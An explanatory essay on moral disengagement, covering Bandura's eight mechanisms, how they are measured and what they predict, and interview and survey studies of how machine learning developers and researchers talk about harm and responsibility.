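# Moral disengagement among machine learning researchers and how to counter it

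## What moral disengagement is

Moral disengagement is a term from social psychology for the ways people do harm, or contribute to it, without feeling that they have broken their own moral standards. The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura developed the idea from the 1970s onwards, largely to explain how soldiers, executioners and terrorists could kill and keep their self-respect. He later applied it to corporations, including the makers of cigarettes and guns. Whether it also describes people who research and build machine learning systems is an open question. Answering it takes care, because Bandura's claim is narrower than the everyday complaint that somebody is "rationalising".

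### How standards restrain people, and when they fail to

In Bandura's account, ordinary people learn standards of right and wrong as children, from what adults teach them, how others react to their behaviour, and the standards they see others hold themselves to. According to *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996), a standard affects conduct only if the person notices what they are doing, judges it against the standard and the circumstances, and responds to that judgement with self-respect or self-reproach. Bandura calls these responses self-sanctions. They matter most before the act, when people foresee how they would feel about themselves afterwards and hold back.

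Moral standards affect behavior only when something activates self-reproach, so two people with identical standards can behave quite differently. Moral disengagement is the reinterpretation that keeps self-reproach from starting. Bandura counts eight forms of it and groups them by what the person reinterprets: the conduct, their own role, the effects, or the victims.

An invented case makes the eight mechanisms easier to tell apart. Six researchers at a company train a model that recognises a person across different cameras by build, gait and clothing. Shopping centres buy it to find lost children. Then a police force buys it and uses it to follow people home from a peaceful demonstration. One of the researchers, Ines, has always thought that police should not track people for protesting, and she has read a news report about what this force does. Her next task is to make the model work better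 in dense crowds. If her self-sanctions operate, she connects the task with the report and expects to think badly of herself if she carries on, so she raises the matter, asks for a restriction in the contract, or turns the task down.

### The eight mechanisms

Suppose instead that Ines carries on. She may have changed how she sees the work itself. Moral justification presents harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose, and Ines can tell herself that better crowd tracking will help find more lost children. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) gives military training as the most striking example, because armies turn civilians into fighters by changing what killing means to them while leaving their moral standards intact. Advantageous comparison sets the conduct beside something worse. If a rival firm matches faces against photographs it took from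 social media without asking, a system that tracks people by their coats and gaits looks restrained by comparison. Bandura also counts the calculation that an act will prevent more suffering than it causes as advantageous comparison. He calls such calculations "quite slippery" because the future is uncertain and human judgement is biased.

Euphemistic labelling describes the conduct in softened or technical words. Ines's team writes about "cross-camera association" and never about following people. Bandura adds that a sentence can also soften conduct by leaving out whoever acted, and he quotes a driver who told police that a telephone pole "was approaching". He considers these three mechanisms the most effective of all because they remove guilt and also let people take pride in what they do, as Ines can in her crowd tracker.

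She may also accept that the tracking is wrong but see her own role in it as negligible. In displacement of responsibility, people believe that somebody else decides and answers for the harm. Ines might reason that managers choose the customers and courts supervise the police. The standard laboratory model is Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which an authority ordered volunteers to punish another person and told them that he took full responsibility. Bandura points out that workplaces rarely do this so openly. Superiors hint, and they avoid asking questions whose answers would compromise them. Displacement doesn't make people careless. Ines might test her code scrupulously and stay late to fix it. Bandura thinks that the best functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no accountability for the effects of their own actions.

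Diffusion of responsibility can happen without a boss to blame. Ines wrote only the part that corrects for changing light, a colleague chose the training videos, another built the interface, and all six team members agreed to the release. Each part looks harmless, and people's attention shifts from the purpose of the whole system to the details of their own part.

Distortion of consequences ranges from not looking at the effects of one's work to disputing the evidence of them. Ines never asks how the police use the model, or she decides that the journalist exaggerated. Distance from the harm makes this easier. Milgram's volunteers obeyed less as the victim's pain became more evident, and Bandura cites a 1970 experiment by H. A. Tilker in which even a strong sense of responsibility did little to restrain people who could not see the harm.

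The remaining two mechanisms concern the victims. Dehumanisation means thinking or writing of them as less than persons. Bandura's examples are mostly brutal, such as torturers who called their prisoners worms, but he also mentions the impersonal dealings that bureaucracy and automation encourage. This milder form is more likely in a technical office, where the people in the footage become "tracks" and "IDs". A paper on tracking needs some word for a track, so the vocabulary alone proves little. What matters is whether Ines still has people in mind when she decides what to do. Attribution of blame means holding the victims or circumstances responsible. Ines might tell herself that the demonstrators knew the square had cameras, or that she had no choice because the company would have failed without the police contract.

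In practice, the mechanisms usually occur together. Bandura describes an interview with Frank Terpil, an American who sold weapons and torture equipment to dictators. Terpil spoke of meeting "consumer needs", did not want to know what his customers did with the goods, and doubted that the staff of Dow Chemical felt any worse about napalm. People also usually disengage gradually. A prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions at first thought about it when he got home, but in the end it was "just another job". Ines's case was gradual too, with the shopping centres coming before the police.

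### Techniques of neutralisation, and what falls outside the theory

Much of this has a precedent in criminology. *Techniques of Neutralization* (Sykes and Matza, 1957) concluded that delinquents accept society's rules but stretch the exceptions. Criminal law already excuses acts done in self-defence or under compulsion, and delinquents privately extend the list. Many sociologists of the 1950s held instead that young offenders belonged to a subculture that reversed respectable values. Sykes and Matza rejected this view because many delinquents felt guilt or shame when caught, admired honest people, and had rules about whom not to rob. Their families also generally told them that crime was wrong.

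Sykes and Matza described five such extensions: denying responsibility, denying that anyone came to harm, denying that the victim is a victim, condemning those who condemn, and appealing to higher loyalties such as friendship. They also argued that an excuse can come before an offence, as well as after it, and make the offence possible. Bandura's theory also puts the excuse before the act.

Ribeaud and Eisner (2010), in *Are Moral Disengagement, Neutralization Techniques, and Self-Serving Cognitive Distortions the Same?*, compared the two lists and found them broadly congruent. Denial of injury matches distortion of consequences, for example, and appeals to higher loyalties are a narrow kind of moral justification. But Sykes and Matza's list lacks advantageous comparison, and Bandura's lacks condemnation of the condemners. If Ines dismisses the critics of police tracking as people who have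 never trained a model, none of Bandura's eight mechanisms quite covers it, so the eight are better treated as a working list than a complete one.

The older theory also helps distinguish moral disengagement from ignorance and from a lack of moral standards. Before Ines read the news report, she didn't know about the harm, so she had nothing to reproach herself with. Bandura does, however, count deliberately avoiding such knowledge, as Terpil did, as moral disengagement. A colleague who sees nothing wrong with tracking protesters has no self-reproach to switch off, so he or she isn't morally disengaged either. Bandura cites research in which adolescents who differed widely in delinquency did not differ in their abstract moral values, which suggests that missing standards explain less misconduct than people might think.

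Moral disengagement is hardest to distinguish from a change in one's standards. Ines might think the question through and conclude that it is acceptable for police to track demonstrators after all. If she would say the same of a rival's product, and of a march she attended herself, she has changed her mind. In moral disengagement, she would keep the old standard for everyone else and exempt her own work.

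### Disengaging or weighing?

Some psychologists doubt that people disengage morally nearly as often as Bandura supposed. Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, argue that people often break one principle to honour another, and that this is ordinary moral reasoning. One of Bandura's examples is Alvin York, a conscientious objector who came to believe that God sometimes permits fighting and became a decorated American soldier in the First World War. Bandura reads the change as moral justification, but York may simply have changed his mind about whether fighting was wrong. People make the same kind of trade-off in invented dilemmas, where they have no misdeed of their own to excuse, and they often report feeling torn. Public statements are also poor evidence that someone's conscience is untroubled, since a tobacco executive under attack is unlikely to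 voice doubts.

Dahl and Waltzer also object to the label itself, because a psychologist who says that someone has disengaged must first decide that the conduct was wrong, and psychology has no method for deciding that. For example, Bandura treated a German minister's pleasure at rising birth rates as lending legitimacy to a harmful practice, because he thought the world had too many people. Readers who don't think the world is overpopulated will see no disengagement in the minister's reaction.

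Bandura replied that theories centred on moral reasoning are incomplete because their proponents rarely measured what people did. The laboratory work he relied on gives him some support. In one experiment that Bandura and colleagues cite, people behaved much more aggressively when an assault was given a sanitised name than when it was called aggression. Renaming the assault added no competing principle to weigh, so reasoning about principles seems unlikely to be the cause. But Bandura and colleagues concede in the same paper that researchers in such experiments assumed that self-excusing thoughts led to the behaviour and did not measure those thoughts.

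The two accounts can also be true of one person. *Moral disengagement revisited* (Bandura, 2017), a letter about drone warfare, describes soldiers who are morally engaged in their mission and disengaged in carrying out the killing it requires. Ines may sincerely care about lost children and also use them to avoid thinking about the demonstrators. So we can't tell from her saying "this will find lost children" whether she is morally disengaged, especially if it is true. Sykes and Matza said explicitly that they were interested in an excuse's function, not its validity, and the function is much harder to observe.

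### From noticing a moral issue to acting on it

Moral disengagement describes how moral action fails. Studies of ethics training often start instead from a model of what moral behaviour requires, which the psychologist James Rest proposed in the 1980s. *Putting the Pieces Back Together*, a paper on the model, describes the four components Rest thought were necessary. Moral sensitivity is recognising a moral problem and seeing the chain of cause and effect that leads to harm. Moral judgement is deciding which action is most justifiable. Moral motivation is putting that action ahead of competing concerns such as money or a deadline. Moral character is having the persistence to go through with it.

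Lewis stresses that the four steps influence one another, so they are not a strict sequence. Ines can fail at any of them. She may never connect crowd tracking with demonstrations, or she may connect them but judge the work acceptable. She may judge it wrong but want her bonus more, or decide to object and then lose her nerve in the meeting. The mechanisms of disengagement seem to affect mainly the earlier steps: softened wording and overlooked consequences make the issue harder to notice, and moral justification distorts her judgement. Losing her nerve is not disengagement, since she would still reproach herself afterwards. Which step fails matters for choosing a remedy, because a course that teaches people to notice moral issues may not improve the other three.

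Rest's model concerns the person, but the management scholar Thomas Jones added in 1991 that the issue also matters. He called this the issue's moral intensity, which includes how near and how immediate the harm is. A researcher may respond to one problem and overlook another because the second is less morally intense.

### Why machine learning research is a plausible setting

Much machine learning work has low intensity in this sense. A researcher sees an accuracy score, while the person whom a camera follows lives in another city and is affected two years later. Military drone operators are also far from the people they kill, but they watch them on video. *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (Bandura, 2017) reports that nearly half of these operators suffer high levels of stress, and attributes it to the close-up images. Ines is also far from the people her work affects, but she doesn't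 see images of them.

The work also comes in reusable parts. One laboratory publishes a method for matching people across cameras, another speeds it up, a company packages it, and a customer whom none of them has met decides where to use it. Large teams divide the labour further. Bandura thought disengagement was easiest for intermediaries, who neither make the decision nor face the people it harms, and many researchers are in roughly that position. They also have high pay and prestige to protect, and he expected decent people to excuse themselves wherever they profit from activities that injure others. In his account of the tobacco industry, the "supporting cast" includes chemists who found that ammonia speeds the body's absorption of nicotine and biotechnologists who engineered a tobacco plant with twice as much nicotine.

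The comparison with tobacco is limited because machine learning has real benefits. Cigarettes kill a large share of the people who use them as intended, whereas the methods that let a camera follow a demonstrator also let a car brake for a pedestrian. These benefits make moral justification unusually easy in machine learning, but they also make the justification more likely to be correct. The other features are just as ambiguous. Distance from the harm leaves some researchers honestly unaware of it and lets others ignore it, and a junior member of a team of two hundred may be right that the decision was never hers.

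The setting only suggests that machine learning researchers may disengage. If they do, they would judge a project more leniently when it is their own than when a stranger proposes it, and they would change what they do, not just what they say, once someone shows them the effects or makes them personally answerable. If they instead name the harms readily, feel torn about them and judge others by the same standard, Dahl and Waltzer's description fits them better. Questionnaires and interviews with developers can test some of these predictions, but finding out whether researchers act differently requires observing their behavior.

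## How moral disengagement is measured and what it predicts

Psychologists cannot directly observe whether someone feels self-reproach, so they infer moral disengagement from the excuses people accept or make. They mostly use questionnaires, though some have also analyzed documents written by companies.

### Two questionnaires and a set of company documents

*Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore, Detert and colleagues, 2012) presents a questionnaire meant to suit any adult. Many earlier ones were for particular groups, such as schoolchildren, athletes and computer hackers. The team tried 74 statements on 454 employed adults and eventually settled on 24, three for each of Bandura's eight mechanisms, plus a short version with one per mechanism. A respondent's score is their average rating of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "Playing dirty is sometimes necessary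 in order to achieve noble ends" represents moral justification, and "Taking personal credit for ideas that were not your own is no big deal" represents distortion of consequences. One of the statements for attribution of blame is that people whose privacy is violated have probably not taken enough care to protect it, which is much like what Ines thought about demonstrators who knew that the square had cameras.

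Most people lean towards rejecting these excuses. In four samples of students and other adults, average scores on the short version ranged from 2.1 to 2.8. Its reliability, or how consistently people answer statements meant to measure the same thing, ranged from .70 to .90 across five samples. Researchers usually want at least .70.

None of these statements is about research. In *Compliance Disengagement in Research*, DuBois, Chibnall and Gibbs (2015) adapted How I Think, a questionnaire about delinquency, to the work of scientists. "Everybody breaks the law, it's no big deal" became "Everybody has conflicts of interest, it's no big deal". The resulting How I Think about Research questionnaire has 33 such statements in four groups: assuming the worst, blaming others, minimising or mislabelling, and self-centred thinking. Most of Bandura's mechanisms fit into these groups. Displacement of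 responsibility, for example, is a way of blaming others, as in the statement "The pressure to get grants almost forces people to take liberties with their data".

DuBois and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 300 researchers and trainees funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its reliability was .92. Its correlation with the short Moore scale was .75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So scientists who accept excuses for lying and petty theft also tend to accept excuses for careless consent procedures, and the two questionnaires seem to measure nearly the same thing. Independent investigators did not score significantly lower than trainees, and scientists with twenty years' experience did not score significantly lower than beginners.

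The research questionnaire covers falsified data, conflicts of interest, the protection of human and animal subjects, and general good practice, which are mostly matters of obeying research rules. Ines could have permission for every video she trained on, report her accuracy honestly, and score very low on moral disengagement, yet still avoid thinking about what the police do with her model. Neither team wrote its questionnaire for AI researchers. A questionnaire for them would need statements about customers, released models and the people a model affects, and someone would have to test whether the answers predict what AI researchers do.

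Moral disengagement can also be measured from documents. White, Bandura and Bero (2009), in *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, studied four industries that make or use tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (a carcinogenic gas used to make plastic) and the mineral dust that causes the lung disease silicosis. They coded internal documents and public statements connected with the industries' research for mechanisms of moral disengagement. They also counted disparagement of critics as a mechanism, although it isn't on Bandura's usual list of eight. Each industry used all but one of the mechanisms.

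Internal documents have the advantage that employees wrote them for one another, not for a psychologist. But a coder must still decide whether a sentence excuses a harm or states what its writer sincerely believed. Dahl and Waltzer's complaint that psychologists have to judge the conduct first is weaker here, because few people now dispute that tobacco and lead damage health. It would be stronger for most AI products, whose harms are more disputed. All four industries were also harmful, so we can't tell how often the makers of a harmless product would write the same things, such as that their research serves a worthy purpose.

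### What people say, choose and do

Researchers who study moral disengagement, or try to counter it, record three kinds of outcome. A stated attitude is what someone says, such as Ines telling an interviewer that police should not track protesters. A task choice is a decision made in an exercise, such as whether to approve an imaginary contract with a police force. Conduct at work is what someone does in their job, such as whether Ines improves the crowd tracker. People's reports of their own past conduct are still only statements to a researcher, so they are weaker evidence of conduct than a record or a colleague's observation.

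Moore and colleagues used all three kinds. In one study, 272 American undergraduates filled in the short questionnaire, and a month later most of them reported how often they had cheated, lied and stolen in 13 specified ways. Their questionnaire scores had a correlation of .31 with this reported misconduct. After the researchers took account of empathy, ruthlessness and how much students cared about being moral, the scores still explained another 3% of the differences in reported misconduct.

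Two further studies used role-playing exercises. In one, about 300 business students imagined being a junior trader at a bank whose supervisor tells them to send a client a fraudulent fax, and 18% wrote that they would send it. The odds of sending it roughly doubled with each additional point on the seven-point moral disengagement scale. In the other, undergraduates played a manager whose team had made a $90,000 mistake. Nobody knew who was at fault, and the manager had to give up half of their own bonus or pick a team member to lose half of theirs. Only 11% picked a team member, and the odds of doing so nearly doubled with each point on the scale. DuBois and colleagues also had scientists choose how they would respond to 16 difficult situations in research. Those who accepted more excuses made fewer sound choices, with a correlation of −.36 in the paper's abstract and −.38 in its results.

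The evidence on conduct at work comes from 141 employees in the southern United States. Supervisors and co-workers rated how often they had seen each employee engage in seven kinds of misconduct, including falsifying receipts, passing on confidential information and deliberately hurting someone. Employees' scores on the moral disengagement questionnaire correlated at .47 with supervisors' ratings and .52 with co-workers' ratings. These correlations are surprisingly high for behaviour that people try to hide, but the employees sent out the survey links themselves and may have chosen colleagues with strong opinions of them.

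Across their four studies, Moore and colleagues found an average correlation of .36 between moral disengagement and unethical outcomes, after correcting for measurement error. That corresponds to about 13% of the differences between people in those outcomes. An earlier review found a correlation of .27 for Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others, although the margins of error overlap. A correlation of .36 is good for personality research, but it is far too weak to predict which employee will do something wrong.

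Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, combined the results of many workplace studies and found that people who morally disengage more commit more misconduct, perform their tasks less well, think more about leaving, and do fewer of the helpful things that their job doesn't require. *Do ethics matter?*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports a correlation of −.34 between moral disengagement and such helpful acts. Ogunfowora and colleagues also tested the process that Bandura proposed. Moral disengagement was associated with more misconduct partly because people noticed moral issues less, judged them more leniently and expected to feel less guilt. Bullying supervisors and office politics were strongly associated with moral disengagement, whereas ethical leaders and fair treatment were only weakly associated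 with less of it. If these relationships are causal, a company might reduce moral disengagement more by dealing with managers who bully than by asking other managers to set a good example.

Much of this misconduct is a poor model for Ines's case. Someone who falsifies expenses or drinks at work harms their employer, but Ines's employer wants her to improve the crowd tracker. What people do on their organisation's behalf is more relevant to her case.

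### When the organisation supplies the excuse

Psychologists call lying to customers or hiding damaging information to benefit the organisation unethical pro-organisational behaviour. Fida, Skovgaard-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *The suspension of morality in organisations*, suspected that it depends less on workers' own excuses than on the excuses they think are normal in their organisation. The researchers call these shared excuses organisational moral disengagement. Their questionnaire has 16 statements, two for each mechanism, such as "In my organisation, it is acceptable to cheat a little to help save jobs". Another is that nobody has to worry about how end users are affected, because they are "just faceless numbers to us".

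Workers who accept such excuses themselves tend to see them in their organisation too, though the two are distinct. In one of the studies, 297 British workers answered the questionnaires, and 154 of them answered again five months later. Those who at first saw more moral disengagement in their organisation were later more willing to deceive others for its benefit, even after Fida and colleagues controlled for the workers' initial willingness. The workers' own moral disengagement made no further measurable difference.

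The largest study covered 3,050 workers in 113 Italian companies. Colleagues largely agreed about how morally disengaged their company was, scoring .95 on an index where 1 means complete agreement. In companies that workers rated as more morally disengaged on average, they were more willing to deceive on the company's behalf and more often kept quiet about problems they noticed. The company average for workers' personal moral disengagement predicted neither behaviour once the organisational score was controlled for. So a laboratory could hire people who rarely excuse misconduct, and they could still learn to excuse it from their teams.

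Fida and colleagues also asked managers whether their company had a code of conduct and an anonymous channel for reporting misconduct. Organisational moral disengagement was lower in companies with a reporting channel but, unexpectedly, higher in companies with a code. I would not abolish a code because of this finding.

Each relationship was weak and not statistically significant on its own (.13 for codes and −.19 for channels), and both became significant only in a model that included codes and channels together. A company may also adopt a code because it has had a scandal.

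These studies measure unethical pro-organisational "behaviour" by asking people whether they agree, for example, that they would misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good. This captures a stated attitude, which is weaker evidence than the word "behaviour" suggests. Fida and colleagues measured silence with a single question about how often people had preferred to say nothing.

### What a high score might mean instead

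People can fake a low score on these questionnaires by disagreeing with every statement. Moore and colleagues found little sign of this in most of their samples, and the main correlations that DuBois and colleagues reported held after a statistical correction for the wish to look good. A more serious problem is that honest answers are ambiguous. Someone who agrees that it is all right to lie to keep friends out of trouble may be excusing a lie, or may think that loyalty to friends sometimes matters more than honesty. Most of the statements are about people in general, so the answers don't show whether someone makes exceptions only for themselves.

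A general score also fits Bandura's theory awkwardly. Moore and colleagues measure a propensity, a fairly stable tendency that varies between people. Bandura described a process that ordinary people apply to some of their actions and not to others, and he later rejected the idea that moral disengagement is a character trait. Ines, for example, may be scrupulous about expenses, friends and colleagues' ideas, and disengage only about the police contract. The Moore scale would not detect disengagement this specific. Newman, Le and colleagues (2020) reviewed the workplace research in *Moral Disengagement at Work* and concluded that psychologists still disagree about how to measure moral disengagement.

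Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that moral disengagement causes misconduct. Moore and colleagues controlled for several traits that might explain both, but they couldn't control for every such trait.

It is also unclear whether the excuse comes before or after the act. The undergraduates filled in Moore's questionnaire a month before they were asked how often they had ever cheated, so some of the cheating probably happened before they filled it in. A student who has shoplifted has a reason to agree that shoplifting is trivial. Moral disengagement and misconduct may well each encourage the other. *Withstanding moral disengagement* (Fida, Paciello and colleagues, 2023) describes moral disengagement as a key link in the process by which workplace misconduct becomes routine.

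Ogunfowora and colleagues found that people who disengage readily expect less guilt before doing wrong but report more guilt and shame afterwards, which suggests that moral disengagement doesn't remove guilt altogether. *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct* reports the same pattern in three studies, one of which used an objective measure of cheating. In its fourth study, people prone to disengagement felt more guilt if they made few excuses immediately after the act, and less if they made many. An excuse may therefore let someone go through with an act but stop working soon afterwards, so a researcher who felt nothing when a model was released might still be open to doubts a week later.

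### One score for eight mechanisms

The eight mechanisms have distinct definitions, but they are hard to tell apart in people's answers. Moore and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding whether answers fall into separate clusters. They compared a model with one cluster for each mechanism to a model in which a single tendency lay behind all 24 answers. Both models scored .91 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, and they differed about as little on the other indices. When the researchers scored each mechanism separately, the reliabilities fell far below .70. DuBois and colleagues could not separate even their four broader groups, and the organisational questionnaire of Fida and colleagues also yields a single score.

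The mechanisms may still be distinct despite this result. Factor analysis compares people with one another, and it shows that those who accept one kind of excuse tend to accept the rest. Pupils who are good at algebra also tend to be good at geometry, but a teacher still has to teach both. Two or three statements per mechanism is also very few, so a longer questionnaire might separate the mechanisms better. Experiments can isolate a single mechanism, which questionnaires cannot do, as when researchers gave an assault a sanitised name and changed nothing else.

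A total score, however, is little help in choosing a remedy. If a laboratory's researchers score high, its managers still don't know whether to name a person responsible for each release, rewrite the documentation in plainer words, or introduce the researchers to people the model affects. Moore and colleagues suggest remedies like these but add that only careful research will show whether they work. A fall in the total score after a training course would be just as hard to interpret, because it would not show which excuse the researchers now found less convincing.

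A better guide is what people say about a particular project. If Ines's team keeps saying that management chooses the customers, displacement of responsibility is a reasonable guess. The company could then make a named researcher answerable for each release in half of its teams, chosen at random, and compare what the two halves release. Checking only whether people still blame management would not be enough, because people who accept one excuse usually accept others. Ines might stop saying that her managers decide and start saying that the rival firm's system is worse, while she continues to improve the crowd tracker.

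## What machine learning developers say about harm and responsibility

The most direct study of moral disengagement among people who build machine learning systems is *Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2022). It reports on 40 interviews with developers in the United States, held between July 2019 and July 2020, about health care tools that predict, for example, whether a patient has a condition or whether an insurer should pay a claim. Most of the developers worked for health care software companies, and 16 were senior managers. The interviewers asked about benefits, harms and regulation, but not directly about who was responsible for preventing harm, so the developers raised that subject themselves.

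### Eight ways of keeping a distance

Many of the developers readily named harms, such as biased or inaccurate predictions and loss of privacy. Some then played down the harm or placed responsibility for it elsewhere. Nichol and colleagues sorted these statements into eight types, listed in the table below. The first four play down the risk, and the last four the developer's responsibility. The last column gives the closest of Bandura's mechanisms.

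| Type of statement | What one developer said, in short | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | Stolen financial data can ruin a life more than most leaked diagnoses | Advantageous comparison |
| Status quo is worse | A person deciding on gut feeling is scarier than a computer | Advantageous comparison |
| Risks justified by benefits | Machine learning has penalised people of colour, but it has much to offer medicine | Moral justification |
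| Not in my AI | Bias may be a problem for medical devices, but decision support carries little risk | Distortion of consequences |
| ML doesn't make decisions | The tool only points, and the clinician decides whether to treat | Displacement of responsibility |
| Off-label use | We intend the product for general good, and the rest depends on the users | Displacement of responsibility |
| Not my job | I'm not a health economist, so my work hasn't tried to optimise for that | Displacement or diffusion of responsibility |
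| Regulation prevents harms | Federal laws already prevent the misuse that worried us | Displacement of responsibility |

Some of these statements match Bandura's mechanisms only loosely. Anyone who evaluates a medical tool has to compare it with what doctors do now, so "the status quo is worse" could be either a finding or an excuse. Three of Bandura's mechanisms are also missing from the table: euphemistic labelling, dehumanisation and attribution of blame. Interviews may be a poor way to detect euphemisms, because a developer who has just been asked about harm will probably answer in terms of harm.

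Other developers made what Nichol and colleagues call morally engaged statements, in which they recognised a moral issue or a conflict of interest, accepted responsibility, or connected it with their own values. One developer said that if a model wrongly flagged someone for a gruelling treatment, the blame would lie at least partly "on our shoulders". Another had worked on software that decides insurance claims. Such software can pay claims it should refuse or refuse claims it should pay, and whoever sets the threshold chooses which mistake will be more common. This developer preferred to err towards paying people, and thought data scientists had "tremendous powers" because their clients rarely understood the choice.

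It is less clear how many developers were engaged and how many disengaged. In their first paper, Nichol and colleagues reported almost no overlap between the two groups. In their fuller analysis of the same interviews, published in 2024, 70% of the developers (28 people) made at least one engaged statement. If the groups barely overlapped, all eight types of distancing came from little more than a dozen developers. There was some overlap, however. The developer who relied on federal laws also said that they probably wouldn't work for their company if they didn't think patients would benefit. The one who compared leaked diagnoses with stolen financial data also disapproved of some uses of such tools, but added with resignation that "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do".

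The two papers also give different impressions of how deeply developers engaged. According to the first, nearly everyone who recognised a moral issue also accepted some responsibility, or at least saw that developers could cause harm. According to the second, most engaged statements showed awareness of a moral issue, and only some went further, for instance by accepting responsibility or describing something the speaker could do. The 70% figure is therefore generous. Few developers described doing anything to prevent harm, though one had persuaded a separate analytics team not to build its predictions around cost.

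### Developers who notice a problem and have nowhere to take it

Some developers may fail to act because they have stopped thinking about the harm, and others because nobody listened when they raised it. Griffin, Green and Welie (2024) offer evidence of the second in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*. Between February and October 2022, they interviewed 40 developers from around the world who worked in finance, health care, technology and other industries. Of the 37 they asked, 27 said that at some point in the previous five years they had been unsure of the ethical thing to do with a data set or a model.

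The developers had few people to turn to with such doubts. Fifteen had asked colleagues or would do so, 11 named their managers, and nine said they had nowhere to go. Only one would have asked the people affected by the system, and nobody mentioned a code of ethics. Four developers had known what they ought to do but been unable to do it. Three of them left their team or company as a result, so they had not morally disengaged.

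In one interview, a developer described building a model for a bank that gave credit cards to people with no credit history. Without that history, the model relied on demographic data, and the developer noticed that it lent much less to women than to men. The developer told their boss, who replied, "Ah, it is what it is." The developer concluded that you are not supposed to mention such things: "You just say, 'It's the algorithm.'" That last remark describes what the workplace expected from someone who had already objected, although quoted alone it would look like a clear case of displaced responsibility.

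Griffin's team also found signs of disengagement. Two developers said they avoided debates about ethics or preferred to concentrate on technical work. Almost half of the 40 considered their occupation neither ethical nor unethical, and several called algorithms "just a tool". Yet 17 said they had the authority to pause a project or withdraw part of a product while they investigated a possible harm, and 13 more could raise the matter with a manager. Many developers also made daily decisions that they saw as technical, such as how much fairness to give up for more safety. A developer who thinks of this as tuning a model may never notice the moral choice. In Rest's model this is a failure of moral sensitivity, which can happen without the developer making any excuse.

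*Excuses, excuses* (2025), by the same three authors, argues that developers are central to AI but "marginalized as moral agents". It uses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's account of what a moral agent needs, and concludes that developers do feel responsible for more than their assigned role. But they lack a community that will question their choices, and often a workplace that lets them act on their conscience. Griffin gave an example of developers being overlooked in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*. An algorithm helped Dutch authorities treat single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as likely benefit fraudsters. The scandal brought down a government, but according to Griffin nobody thought to include the developers in the public discussion. She would leave legal liability with the companies that deploy such systems, but expect developers to explain their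 choices.

This explanation resembles Fida and colleagues' finding that workers learn excuses from their organisations, and it accounts for the credit-card developer better than a theory about individual conscience does. Developers could also use it as an excuse, by saying that society never asked. The interviews probably overstate how much developers care about ethics, because people who volunteer to talk about it are likely to care more than those who ignore the invitation.

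### From product developers to researchers

Nichol and colleagues recruited developers almost entirely from companies. These developers worked on products with a stated purpose, a clinician to read the output and a regulator to satisfy. A university researcher who publishes a better training method may have none of these. Instead of "the clinician decides", the researcher would say "whoever builds the product decides", which is vaguer and harder to check. It may also be true more often, because the researcher has less control over the outcome.

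Some of what developers say seems to apply to researchers too. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) cites a review of 38 papers on AI practitioners. Many of the practitioners were unsure who was responsible for moral failures, which led developers to point to users or senior management. In *This is Just a Prototype*, developers had ethical concerns but thought them irrelevant during development, and a researcher with an early result could easily think the same. Griffin and colleagues' sample also included seven people in academia. A robotics researcher in the study worried that their work might eventually cost people in their own community their jobs. They did not look for help with this, because the only advice available was on how to make the grant proposal sound good. Their work was judged by inventions and publications, so the pressure came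 from funding and careers rather than from customers.

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are harder to judge from these interviews. Neither team reported separate results for them, and both finished interviewing before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Their staff resemble product developers because their employer decides what to release, and university researchers because their models have no single use. But a laboratory that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut them off, so "it depends on the users" is a weaker defence there than for a professor who has published a method.

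A much larger survey allows a rough comparison between universities and industry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in summer 2024 who had recently published AI papers, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents in companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI. But the two groups had similar views on training data: 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need explicit permission from the creators of text and images. That gives some reason to expect similar attitudes in both places. However, the survey groups all companies together, so the views of a few laboratories would hardly affect the averages. Also, only 7.6% of the people invited took part.

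### How much researchers disagree about harm

AI researchers don't broadly agree on which kinds of work are harmful. If they did, a colleague who defended such work would at least owe them an explanation. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people what one thing about AI worried them most and sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories. The most common answer, deliberate use for harm, accounted for 11%, followed by misinformation at 9%. Lost jobs accounted for 7% and existential risk for 3%. A few respondents had no worries, including one who wrote "Nothing, it's just a software," and slightly fewer, about 1%, feared that progress would slow down.

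The answers also depend on the question. According to a forum post by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely various outcomes were, and the median researcher gave extremely bad ones such as human extinction a chance of about 5%. This doesn't contradict the 3%, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such forecasts at all, because a probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are.

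On balance, researchers are optimistic. In the 2024 survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a British survey from 2023, the figures for the public were 57% and 28%. Researchers may be more hopeful because they know the technology better, or because they have more to gain from it. People who think AI does more harm than good may also avoid the field or leave it, in which case those who remain didn't have to persuade themselves of its benefits. The 2024 survey can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. A developer who says the benefits justify the risks is repeating the majority view of the profession, so the statement reveals very little about that developer's conscience.

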